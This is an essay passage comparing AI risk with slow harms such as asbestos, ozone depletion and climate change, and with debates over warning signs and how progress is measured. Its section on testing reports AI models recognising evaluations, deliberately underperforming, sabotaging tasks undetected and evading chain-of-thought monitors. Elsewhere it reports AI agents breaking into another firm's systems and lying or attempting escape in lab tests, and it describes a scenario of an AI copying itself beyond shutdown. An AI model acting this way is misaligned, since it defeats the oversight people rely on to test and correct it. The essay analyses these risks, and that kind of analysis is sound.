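That study, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), is the best-known collection of slow responses. Its fourteen case studies include radiation, CFCs and asbestos. The editors chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists understood by then, and governments had once regarded all of them as harmless. We therefore can't use the collection to estimate how often people respond late, but it is more useful for seeing how a response can fail after someone has noticed the harm.

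Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked jagged, like glass, under a microscope. A year later, a London doctor, Montague Murray, examined a 33-year-old man who said he was the only survivor of ten people who had worked in the same room. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but nobody checked the man's story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. By 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

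British officials finally studied asbestos workers in the late 1920s and found lung scarring in 66% of those with at least twenty years in the job. The government brought in dust controls in 1931, but these covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors prosecuted only two firms or people for breaking them in the next 37 years. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos also causes mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year of diagnosis. Britain decided on a complete ban in 1998.

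The delays look like this beside those for CFCs and carbon dioxide, if we take the Charney report of 1979 as the first clear warning about the climate:

| Harm | Clear warning | First binding limits | Ban or phase-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898 | 1931, after 33 years | 1998, after 100 years |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1978, after 4 years (US aerosols) | 1996, after 22 years (rich countries) |
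| Carbon dioxide | 1979 | 2005, after 26 years (Kyoto Protocol) | None |

The Netherlands' delay in banning asbestos increased the number of victims. A Dutch study made for Greenpeace estimated that a ban in 1965, instead of 1993, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. The exact figure deserves some caution because Greenpeace campaigns for such bans, but experts had accepted the link between asbestos and mesothelioma by 1965, 28 years before the Dutch ban.

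The asbestos case also undermines the idea that slow harm gives evidence time to build up. The diseases appear ten to forty years after a worker breathes the dust. By the time doctors could prove that the dust of one period had killed people, factories were cleaner, and companies could say the danger was past. Nobody could prove them wrong for another few decades. Murray himself had told the 1906 inquiry that conditions were improving and the disease was now less likely. Gee and Greenberg call this gap in the evidence the "latency lacuna".

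A danger can be slow because the harm builds up gradually in plain sight, or because the harm appears long after its cause. Evidence accumulates in time only in the first case. Cholera, by contrast, makes people ill soon after they drink contaminated water. When the physician John Snow recommended removing the handle of a London water pump in 1854, the authorities did so the next day, although most experts rejected his theory. The removal cost almost nothing, which also helped. AI companies could easily use the asbestos companies' excuse because they replace their models so often. If a study showed after five years that relying on AI had weakened people's judgement, a company could answer that the study concerned an obsolete model.

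Action also came long after the harm was noticed because, as with greenhouse gases, the people who profited were not the ones who suffered most. The asbestos company Turner Brothers made a profit of almost £9 million in 1965, its best year, but the scheme that paid £1 a week to the widows of men who died of asbestosis had hardly changed since the 1930s. Even the workers did not reliably support the inspectors, because they needed their jobs.

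One of the biggest pushes for action came in 1982 from a television documentary about Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman dying of mesothelioma after only a few months' work at an asbestos plant. The government responded by carrying out recommendations an official inquiry had made three years earlier. Unions and members of parliament had been pressing for years, so Grace could fairly count this as accumulating concern. But years of evidence hadn't been enough to get the recommendations carried out without something resembling an alarm.

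### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution argue that governments are too quick to act against dangers that turn out to be imaginary. The European Environment Agency asked industry representatives for examples while preparing its 2001 volume, but received none it considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the agency's second volume (2013), Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that someone had called a false alarm, mostly from a few books by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and scientists later had high confidence, meaning at least 67%, that the risk did not exist.

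Four cases passed:

- Officials had American farmers plant extra corn in 1971 because they expected a plant disease to devastate the crop again.
- The United States set out to vaccinate its whole population against swine flu in 1976, and the epidemic never came.
- From 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes cancer in rats but apparently not in people.
- It was slow to allow producers to treat food with radiation, which kills germs.

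In about a third of the 88 cases, the danger was real. Acid rain, for example, had damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the evidence was still unsettled. The rest included scares that had led to no regulation, such as the supposed link between the measles vaccine and autism, and cases where critics had looked at only one of several risks.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their numbers support a narrower claim, that four of the 88 alleged false alarms met a strict test. That doesn't measure the share of all regulations that were unnecessary. Some of the unsettled cases may turn out to be false alarms. The definition also leaves out alarms that did harm without any regulation, such as the vaccine scare, which persuaded many British parents not to vaccinate their children. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other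 researchers might sort the cases differently.

The review supports the optimists in one respect, in that critics had listed real dangers as scares partly because somebody had dealt with them. In the late 1970s Americans debated whether to ban nitrites, which preserve bacon and prevent botulism, because scientists had found that they can form cancer-causing chemicals. The government required less nitrite and the addition of vitamin C or a similar substance, and within a year of when monitoring began, nearly all bacon had no detectable amounts of those chemicals. Critics remembered this quick and cheap success as one of the great unfounded scares. Many other successes like it may have been forgotten.

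In another respect, the review is evidence against this view. If regulators rarely act on a danger that proves imaginary, they are probably waiting for strong evidence. Waiting produces few false alarms but many late responses. It does little damage when a mistake kills a limited number of people and the government can correct it afterwards, but it is much riskier when the damage is irreversible.

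### "We wouldn't let that happen"

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano calls it wishful thinking to answer a story of doom with "we wouldn't let that happen", because people can fail at even very basic challenges, especially new ones. He also thinks there may be no strong agreement about the danger until AI systems already pose a meaningful risk of existential catastrophe each year. Even then, the world might respond in a way that achieves nothing.

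This is a good answer to Adams, whose law allows no exceptions, and the asbestos record supports it. It is a weaker answer to Schubert, who never claimed that people always react in time, because it shows that people can fail to do so but not how often they fail. A reader who thought failure was certain should still move towards Schubert's view.

Even if societies deal with most slow harms, they still have good reason to prepare for an existential risk from AI. Taken at face value, Shah's 90% leaves a 10% chance that AI systems are not safe without further work. If the world faced three independent dangers of this kind, each with a 90% chance of a timely response, it would have only about a 73% chance of getting through all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

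Another objection is that AI may weaken the people and tools needed to correct the problem. This did not happen in the ozone case, since CFCs did not make chemists less competent or parliaments less independent. In the asbestos case, directors of Turner Brothers tried to suppress Doll's findings, but he published anyway. An American manufacturer refused to show its records to the physician Irving Selikoff, who used trade union records instead. The truth came out because people outside the companies had their own evidence and were free to use it.

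Davidson gives the most detailed version of this objection when he tries to build the best case against his own view. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms competing for customers. Most people don't want to hear that humanity is losing control, so they choose AI systems that play down the danger. Those systems are accurate about anything a user can check but misleading about the distant future. A few companies sell truthful AI, but everyone else disputes that it is any more truthful and takes its warnings as an insult. People who do take the warnings seriously tend to use AI less and start fewer AI companies, so their share of wealth and influence shrinks. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected.

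He answers, as Carl Shulman does, that such a halfway state might not last. Millions of AI systems, each thinking more than a hundred times faster than a person, would spend years working to make AI more trustworthy, and each improvement would help with the next. If the AI systems were secretly sabotaging this work, the danger would be an AI takeover rather than gradual drift. But he accepts that AI might stay slightly untrustworthy for a long time, or that people might know how to make it truthful and choose not to.

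The objection succeeds only if people lose the means of correction before most of them recognise the harm. If they recognise it while they still have independent records, honest AI advisers and governments that need their support, Davidson's optimism is reasonable. The history of asbestos suggests that records should be kept before anyone knows what they will be needed for. Molly Newhouse, a researcher in London, linked mesothelioma to merely living near an asbestos factory by using files that a hospital had kept since 1917.

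## The view that AI differs too much for the comparison to hold

Optimists and pessimists about slow harms both draw conclusions about AI from past cases, such as ozone depletion and climate change. Some people think AI is too different from these cases for either side's reasoning to hold. Some of them say the comparison makes AI look too safe, because scientists could measure carbon dioxide for decades, while a dangerous AI system might give no usable warning. Others say it makes AI look too dangerous, because global warming follows from well-tested physics and no comparable theory predicts an AI catastrophe.

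The differences that critics of the comparison point to could count against the claim that harm from AI could build up unnoticed, the claim that people would notice it, or both. Two scenarios make it easier to tell which.

In the decisive scenario, a company trains an AI system to do AI research. The system passes every safety test, and the company lets it help design its successors. Two years later the successors run most of the company's computers. One of them has a goal that nobody intended. Within a few days it copies itself around the world, and nobody can shut it down. In the accumulative scenario, the democracy described earlier automates its companies, ministries and army over twenty or thirty years, until its citizens can no longer resist their government.

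### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky argues in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that no event will ever make it obvious to everyone that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is close. AGI is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can.

Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10% of the time. When three real students sat together, five groups out of eight did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. He thinks this happens because nobody wants to look frightened, so each person stays calm while glancing at the others, who look calm too. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, because most alarms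 are false. But everybody hears it and knows the others heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

Yudkowsky expects AI to produce many warning signs but no clear alarm, because even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People who can't see how to do something feel much the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty.

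He also suspected that experts who called AGI distant had no real forecast behind the claim. At a conference, he asked a panel of them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two gave tentative answers. In a 2017 survey led by Katja Grace, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. The survey asked other researchers almost the same question, about automating every occupation, and their answer was 121 years. One reader of the essay offered a more mundane explanation for the gap. The second group had first given dates for a series of increasingly difficult occupations, and may have put the last date very late to stay consistent.

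Yudkowsky also doesn't think a milestone could settle the matter, since people can always reply that the task was easier than it looked. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess needs less general intelligence than they had supposed. Two of his opponents, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, have since given a better example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They point out that language models can now arguably pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. AI researchers had treated the test as their guiding goal for decades, but it lost significance once models could pass it.

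The cause of the ozone hole was also disputed until research flights in 1987 settled it, but nobody knows what measurement would settle how far away AGI is.

But governments began banning CFC aerosols years before those flights. People can therefore act on smoke alone, as Grace argues and as Yudkowsky wants them to. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from the research institute he co-founded, announced the essay by quoting its closing choice: "You can either act despite that, or not act."

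He doubts that most people will, because of what he calls the law of continued failure. A country careless enough to use a nine-digit number as the password for everyone's bank account will not respond sensibly after thieves steal a hundred million of those numbers, since a country that could respond well would have avoided the mistake. British asbestos policy fits this law fairly well, but the Montreal Protocol doesn't, because governments that had let CFC production grow again in the mid-1980s later tightened the treaty repeatedly.

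The fire-alarm argument is a reason to doubt that governments would agree in time to prevent the decisive scenario. It doesn't show that the danger would go unnoticed, since many people would see signs of it. The argument has little bearing on the accumulative scenario, which doesn't depend on any single invention. Voters could object to any of the steps in that scenario without knowing how close AGI was.

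### Would a warning shot help?

An event with many victims might seem harder to dismiss than a chess match. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 page accompanying their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs MIRI, write that such events may happen but advise against relying on them.

One reason is that people can learn from a disaster only if they can find its cause. In 1967 a fire in the cabin of Apollo 1 killed its three astronauts. NASA's engineers understood every component, so they could trace the fire to its probable source, a worn wire near a leaking coolant line in an atmosphere of pure oxygen. Six of the seven crews that NASA later sent to land on the moon succeeded. AI developers can't trace failures this way, because they train their systems instead of designing them part by part. When a system misbehaves, they retrain it until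 the behaviour becomes rare. Chatbots were still flattering their users in August 2025, months after widely reported cases in which flattery had contributed to psychosis and suicide.

Early failures may also look nothing like the final one. Because warming depends on total emissions, the first degree gives some idea of what the second will be like. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI doesn't work this way, because a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. AI systems have already lied to their developers and tried to escape from the computers they ran on, but only some of the time and in artificial laboratory tests, and most of the world paid little attention.

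People who hold this view expect a superintelligent system to leave no survivors, so a disaster that people survive would probably involve a fairly weak system. The survivors might then learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies could argue that they must hurry to build better defences, or that a more intelligent system would have recognised the terrorist and refused to help.

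Yudkowsky and Soares use the Covid pandemic as their main precedent. Biosecurity experts had warned for years about laboratory accidents and about experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Nobody could rule out such an accident as the pandemic's cause, yet the experiments continued in most of the world, though the United States seemed inclined to stop funding them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, by contrast, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a shock mostly helps people who have a plan ready.

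On that last point the ozone case is on their side, since treaty talks were already under way when the hole appeared.

Their claim that superintelligence gives no warning shots needs more support. It depends on AI systems passing quickly from being too weak to do much damage to being too strong to stop. If they spend several years in between, some will probably try something dangerous and fail in public. In the decisive scenario, the successors take over the company's computers over two years, which would leave many chances for such a failure. The argument does show that climate change is no basis for the comforting inference that early harm from AI will resemble later harm on a smaller scale and alert people to it.

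### Testing a system that can recognise a test

An AI system can behave differently because someone is measuring it, unlike the ozone over Halley Bay. *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* mentions an early program that learned to recognise when it was in a test environment. It behaved well there, but its faults returned when people tried to use it for real.

Researchers have since seen signs of this in far more capable systems. In September 2025, Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI for deception, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported that advanced models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The models misbehaved less when they thought this.

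A safety test provides less evidence if dangerous AI systems can recognise it and behave well while being tested. Suppose that one AI system in five is dangerous, and that a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and never fails a safe one. A system that passes then has about a 2% chance of being dangerous (0.02 ÷ 0.82). But if dangerous systems recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do, the test catches only 45% of them, and a system that passes has a 12% chance of being dangerous (0.11 ÷ 0.91). If they always recognise it, the chance after a pass is 20%, the same as before the test. Repeating a test that dangerous systems always recognise therefore adds no evidence, whereas taking more ozone readings averages out random errors.

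Developers have one partial remedy, which is to scan a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that current models write out before they answer, for signs of deception. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that described this method as valuable but "fragile".

The method has already become less reliable. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's technical documentation, which reports a "substantial" decrease for answers of most lengths. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9%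 on a measure of this control, compared with 16.1% for Sol.

When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks unnoticed. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) adds that part of the model's reasoning is not in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist and several colleagues thought the press had caused undue alarm about this.

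Most of these results come from tests in which people told the model to hide, so they measure its ability to hide rather than its tendency to do so. OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals messages inside ordinary-looking text, and thinks this may largely confine the risk to tasks that need less reasoning.

Astra behaves better than Sol by other measures. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* also describes a test the company designed after its AI agents broke into the systems of the AI firm Hugging Face in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and Astra did so in none.

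The fall from 48% to zero may well reflect a real improvement, but a model that behaved well because it recognised the test would also score zero. Nobody studying the atmosphere has had this problem. Researchers would normally tell the two cases apart by reading the model's reasoning, but that has just become harder.

In other ways, AI is easier to study than the atmosphere. Developers can run the same system thousands of times under different conditions, while climate scientists have only one planet. Narayanan and Kapoor add that developers can look inside a system and use other AI to detect deception. They consider deception important but call it "a mere engineering problem".

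An AI system might recognise when it is being tested and hide dangerous behaviour. Of all the differences, this one gives the most reason to doubt that people would notice the danger in the decisive scenario. Monitoring the ozone layer worked because ozone does not behave differently when it is measured. The difference matters little in the accumulative scenario, because statisticians can count jobs and soldiers whether or not any AI system cooperates, at least until AI systems start producing the statistics.

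### A catastrophe without a tested theory

The second camp begins with the evidence for the danger. Climate forecasts rest on tested physics and have mostly been accurate, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nothing similar exists for AI. They accept a probability as sound if it comes from past events, as when an insurer counts car accidents, or from a precise model, as when a poker player calculates odds from the rules of the game. Forecasters of AI risk have neither, so they rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more.

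Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI a *speculative risk*, meaning that its true probability might be zero and further research could rule it out. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Later observations settled the question. They contrast this kind of risk with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mainly from how events will unfold, so more observation would do little to reduce it. They think governments should avoid drastic restrictions based on a speculative risk, because many reasonable people reject the beliefs behind such restrictions.

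The commenter on Astral Codex Ten who doubted that narrow AI leads to superintelligence made a simpler version of this objection. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, replied that nobody expects a program for deciding parole to become superintelligent. But a single learning method can now learn much more than it once could. One system, AlphaZero, taught itself Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, and later systems learned to play unfamiliar games in a simulated three-dimensional world.

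Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar progression, which they call a ladder of generality, but warn that what looks like one more step may turn out to be many. For example, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth College AI conference hoped that ten men could make significant progress in two months. Both sides see a trend, but neither has a number for how much danger comes with each step, equivalent to the Charney report's 3°C.

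The missing theory weakens the claim that AI harm is on its way in either scenario, but it is no reason to think that AI is safe. It also weakens the claim that people would notice the harm early. The early warnings about CFCs and carbon dioxide came from theory. Without a theory, people would have to wait for the damage to show, as they did with the ozone hole.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, also rejects the idea of a separate class of speculative risks. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of the estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and a quarter were above 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war.

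The group's main example is Covid. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two views of the virus. "Growthers" extrapolated the growth in infections and expected a pandemic, while "base-raters" thought that very bad outcomes were rare and that the forecast depended on too many unproven assumptions. The base-raters were wrong, and the AI Futures Project thinks people make the same error when they set speculative risks aside, because they are very uncertain about the danger but act as if they were certain of being safe.

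Covid is an example that favors the group's case, because epidemiologists had earlier pandemics to study and could see infections growing exponentially. The group admits that AI is a harder case than nuclear war, and it mentions the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet, which came to nothing. Its best argument is that Narayanan and Kapoor are inconsistent. They want governments to worry that AI will erode social trust and weaken democracy, although nobody has a precise model of those harms either. If the lack of a theory rules out the decisive scenario, it also rules out much of the accumulative one.

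### AI as an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor also give positive reasons for expecting AI to stay manageable. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which changed the world over decades. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing useful products, and the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. They argue that most benefits and dangers come from use, so even sudden progress in the laboratory would reach society gradually.

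Their historical example is electricity. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. For AI, they cite an August 2024 survey that found 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

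Experiences like that lead Narayanan and Kapoor to expect organisations to try AI on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones. They imagine a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it control of a factory.

For the dangers that remain, they recommend *resilience*, the ability to absorb a shock without losing what matters. They want governments to protect whistleblowers, strengthen computer security, support a free press and require companies to report failures. These measures would help no matter which view of AI is right. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies, because a single flaw could affect everyone at once.

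Slow diffusion makes AI more like climate change, though, because fossil fuels also spread through the economy over decades and became hard to give up. Narayanan and Kapoor reject talk of catastrophe, but their timetable fits the accumulative scenario well. They acknowledge that their concerns roughly match Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, and they consider such harms extremely serious, though unlikely to be existential. Their account of social media shows how correction can fail even when adoption takes years. People can usually tell whether a car was at fault in a crash, but researchers still disagree about what harm recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act.

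There is also some tension in their use of history. They think past events are no guide to the probability of an AI catastrophe, but they rely on the history of electricity and computers to predict how fast AI will spread. They could answer that technologies have spread slowly many times and that nobody has ever seen an AI catastrophe. That is a fair distinction, but it holds only if AI spreads for the same reasons as earlier technologies did.

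### The answer from AI Futures

AI Futures Project thinks the comparison doesn't hold. Companies had to buy and install older prediction tools, and committees had to approve them, but anyone can open a chatbot. One study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures are consistent with people using AI for a low share of their working hours, because a doctor who asks one question a week counts as a user. The group replies that hours are a poor measure of influence, since an official could take an entire tariff policy from a chatbot in one session.

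More importantly, the AI Futures Project thinks the average user is irrelevant. In its forecast, the danger comes from AI companies, governments and armed forces, and the companies use their own systems to speed up AI research. Caution in hospitals would not slow this. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, and they expect AI to take over AI research gradually. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but it argues that continuous progress can still be dangerously fast, comparing it to skiing down Mount Everest.

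The two sides also disagree about whether the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to the need to gather experience safely on real roads. The AI Futures Project replies that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay comes from how much data today's AI needs, and future systems may need less. One of its readers, who had taught people to ride motorcycles, doubted this because learners make steering movements that nobody has explained to them. They may be using abilities that evolved long before motorcycles and that AI lacks.

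Slow diffusion is therefore good evidence that people would have time to notice the accumulative scenario, though not that they would stop it. Slow diffusion offers little protection in the decisive scenario, where the company uses the system internally before anyone else has to adopt it. OpenAI evidently takes the danger from internal use seriously, since it now requires models like Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before its own staff can use them.

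The AI Futures Project accepts part of the climate comparison. It says earlier generations could have made climate change much easier to deal with, for example by building more nuclear power stations, and concludes that people should prepare for AI even if the danger is 25 or 50 years away. This argument assumes only that starting late makes a problem harder to solve, so it doesn't require AI to behave like the atmosphere.

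For both camps, the paperclip robot raises the question of whether a system behaves the same way when more is at stake. Trying out AI on minor tasks protects people only if it does. The robot would fail its trial because it doesn't know that anyone is judging it. A system that could recognise a trial might run errands perfectly for years and still behave differently when the stakes were higher. Narayanan and Kapoor expect better methods of detecting deception to deal with this. One of the main methods became less effective between Sol and Astra, though Narayanan and Kapoor would not want anyone to depend on a single method.

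## How much warning time there would be

Optimists and pessimists about slow harms make opposite assumptions about whether people will have enough time to respond. For ozone depletion, scientists can now roughly date the warning, the response and the catastrophe that the response prevented. Nobody can do that for AI yet, partly because people don't agree on what to measure.

### Measuring what AI can do

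Ozone researchers had a physical quantity to measure, a baseline from before the damage, and instruments in several countries that CFC producers didn't control. Climate researchers had Keeling's carbon dioxide readings and, later, air bubbles trapped in Antarctic ice, which show that the air held about 280 parts per million of the gas before the industrial age. Ozone readings measure the harm directly. Climate scientists can estimate the expected harm from its cause, carbon dioxide, because each doubling of the gas warms the planet by about 3°C.

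Most published measures of AI track capability, which is neither the harm nor, by itself, its cause. The best known comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's *time horizon* as the length of task at which it should succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. METR measures length by how long the task takes a human expert. It hires skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve of roughly this form:

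chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the system's 50% horizon, and β describes how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster. A system with that horizon still can't do everything a person can do in two hours. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

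In May 2026 METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the best systems failed too few of the tasks to fix the curve's position. In November it published results from longer, more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which warns that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that progress remains exponential on some tasks but that AI is weaker where success depends on judgement. For instance, when METR asked AI models to design new tests, its staff considered none of them useful.

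The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress.

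A larger error may come from the choice of tasks, because METR's are tidier than ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports how often AI agents completed real research tasks inside the company on their own. Between March and October, the share rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam calculates from OpenAI's data that the company's agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. For Google the figure is nine minutes. Estimates extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

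An 80% standard is strict, and by OpenAI's figures a 50% horizon on its real tasks would be around two or three hours. The gap is still large, though, and its effect on forecasts depends on whether it is growing. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so a forecast that ignored it would be wrong by about 20 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening because the length of real tasks that AI can handle is growing much more slowly than METR's trend. If he is right, the forecasts could be wrong by many years.

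The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. As a rule of thumb, Naam equates five points with one doubling of the 80% horizon. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, which by that rule is a doubling about every four months. The two measures give about the same pace, but both depend heavily on tasks that a computer can mark.

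### What only the companies can see

The most alarming evidence concerns the use of AI to improve AI, and the companies hold most of it internally. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published an index of how far it had automated its own research. Using its own models as raters, it judged that Claude "led" less than 1% of this work in February and 26% in August, though under human supervision. No percentage would obviously call for a halt, but near 100% people would be leading almost none of the research.

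Anthropic also let METR examine its data from August to October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI but considered both numbers very uncertain.

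Anthropic's safety policy sets the closest thing any AI measure has to an agreed alarm level. It counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" when it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

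Outsiders can't check this properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the reason. It also acknowledges that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison.

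In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI), the blogger thezvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace of progress had hardly changed, and that the acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. The ozone equivalent would be if the only station measuring Antarctic ozone had belonged to DuPont, which made ozone-depleting CFCs. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to publish indicators of this acceleration.

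### Measuring people's loss of influence

National statistics give better warning of the accumulative scenario than tests of AI do. Kulveit and colleagues use workers' share of national income and consumer spending's share of the economy. Government statisticians have recorded both for decades, and AI companies have no control over them.

A fall in workers' share of income to well below its historical range would be worrying. A small fall would be hard to interpret, because by one official measure the share dropped several points after 2000, long before AI could have caused it. Consumer spending would be a poor warning sign, because it would stay high if wages disappeared but the government paid everyone an allowance. Both figures would also change only after firms had reorganised around AI.

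Conversations with chatbots might show a change earlier. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might be disempowering users by distorting their beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but the rate had risen over time, and users rated potentially disempowering conversations more highly than others. A service with 100 million conversations a day could have tens of thousands of severe cases a day without many complaints. The study doesn't establish that these conversations actually disempowered anyone, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it on the same data.

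| Measure | What it tracks | Who controls the data | Alarming reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic ozone | Harm | Public research bodies | Below 220 Dobson units |
| Carbon dioxide | Cause of harm | Public research bodies | None agreed, but each doubling brings about 3°C |
| Time horizon | Capability | METR | None agreed |
| Epoch index | Capability | Epoch AI; companies for unreleased models | Twice the earlier pace, under Anthropic's policy |
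| Anthropic's automation index | Use of AI in AI research | Anthropic | None agreed |
| Workers' share of income | Dependence on human work | Government statisticians | A lasting fall well below the historical range |
| Chatbot conversations | Possible harm to users | AI companies | None agreed |

### How much time there was to spare for ozone

The time to spare is the warning time minus the response time, here split into three parts:

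S = W − A − M − L

where *W* is the warning time, *A* the time to reach an agreement, *M* the time to carry out the measures, and *L* the time after that until the accumulated damage stops growing. For this calculation, *W* has to run to the date on which the damage would pass the critical level if nobody acted. If it ran only to the last moment for effective action, the formula would subtract the later delays twice.

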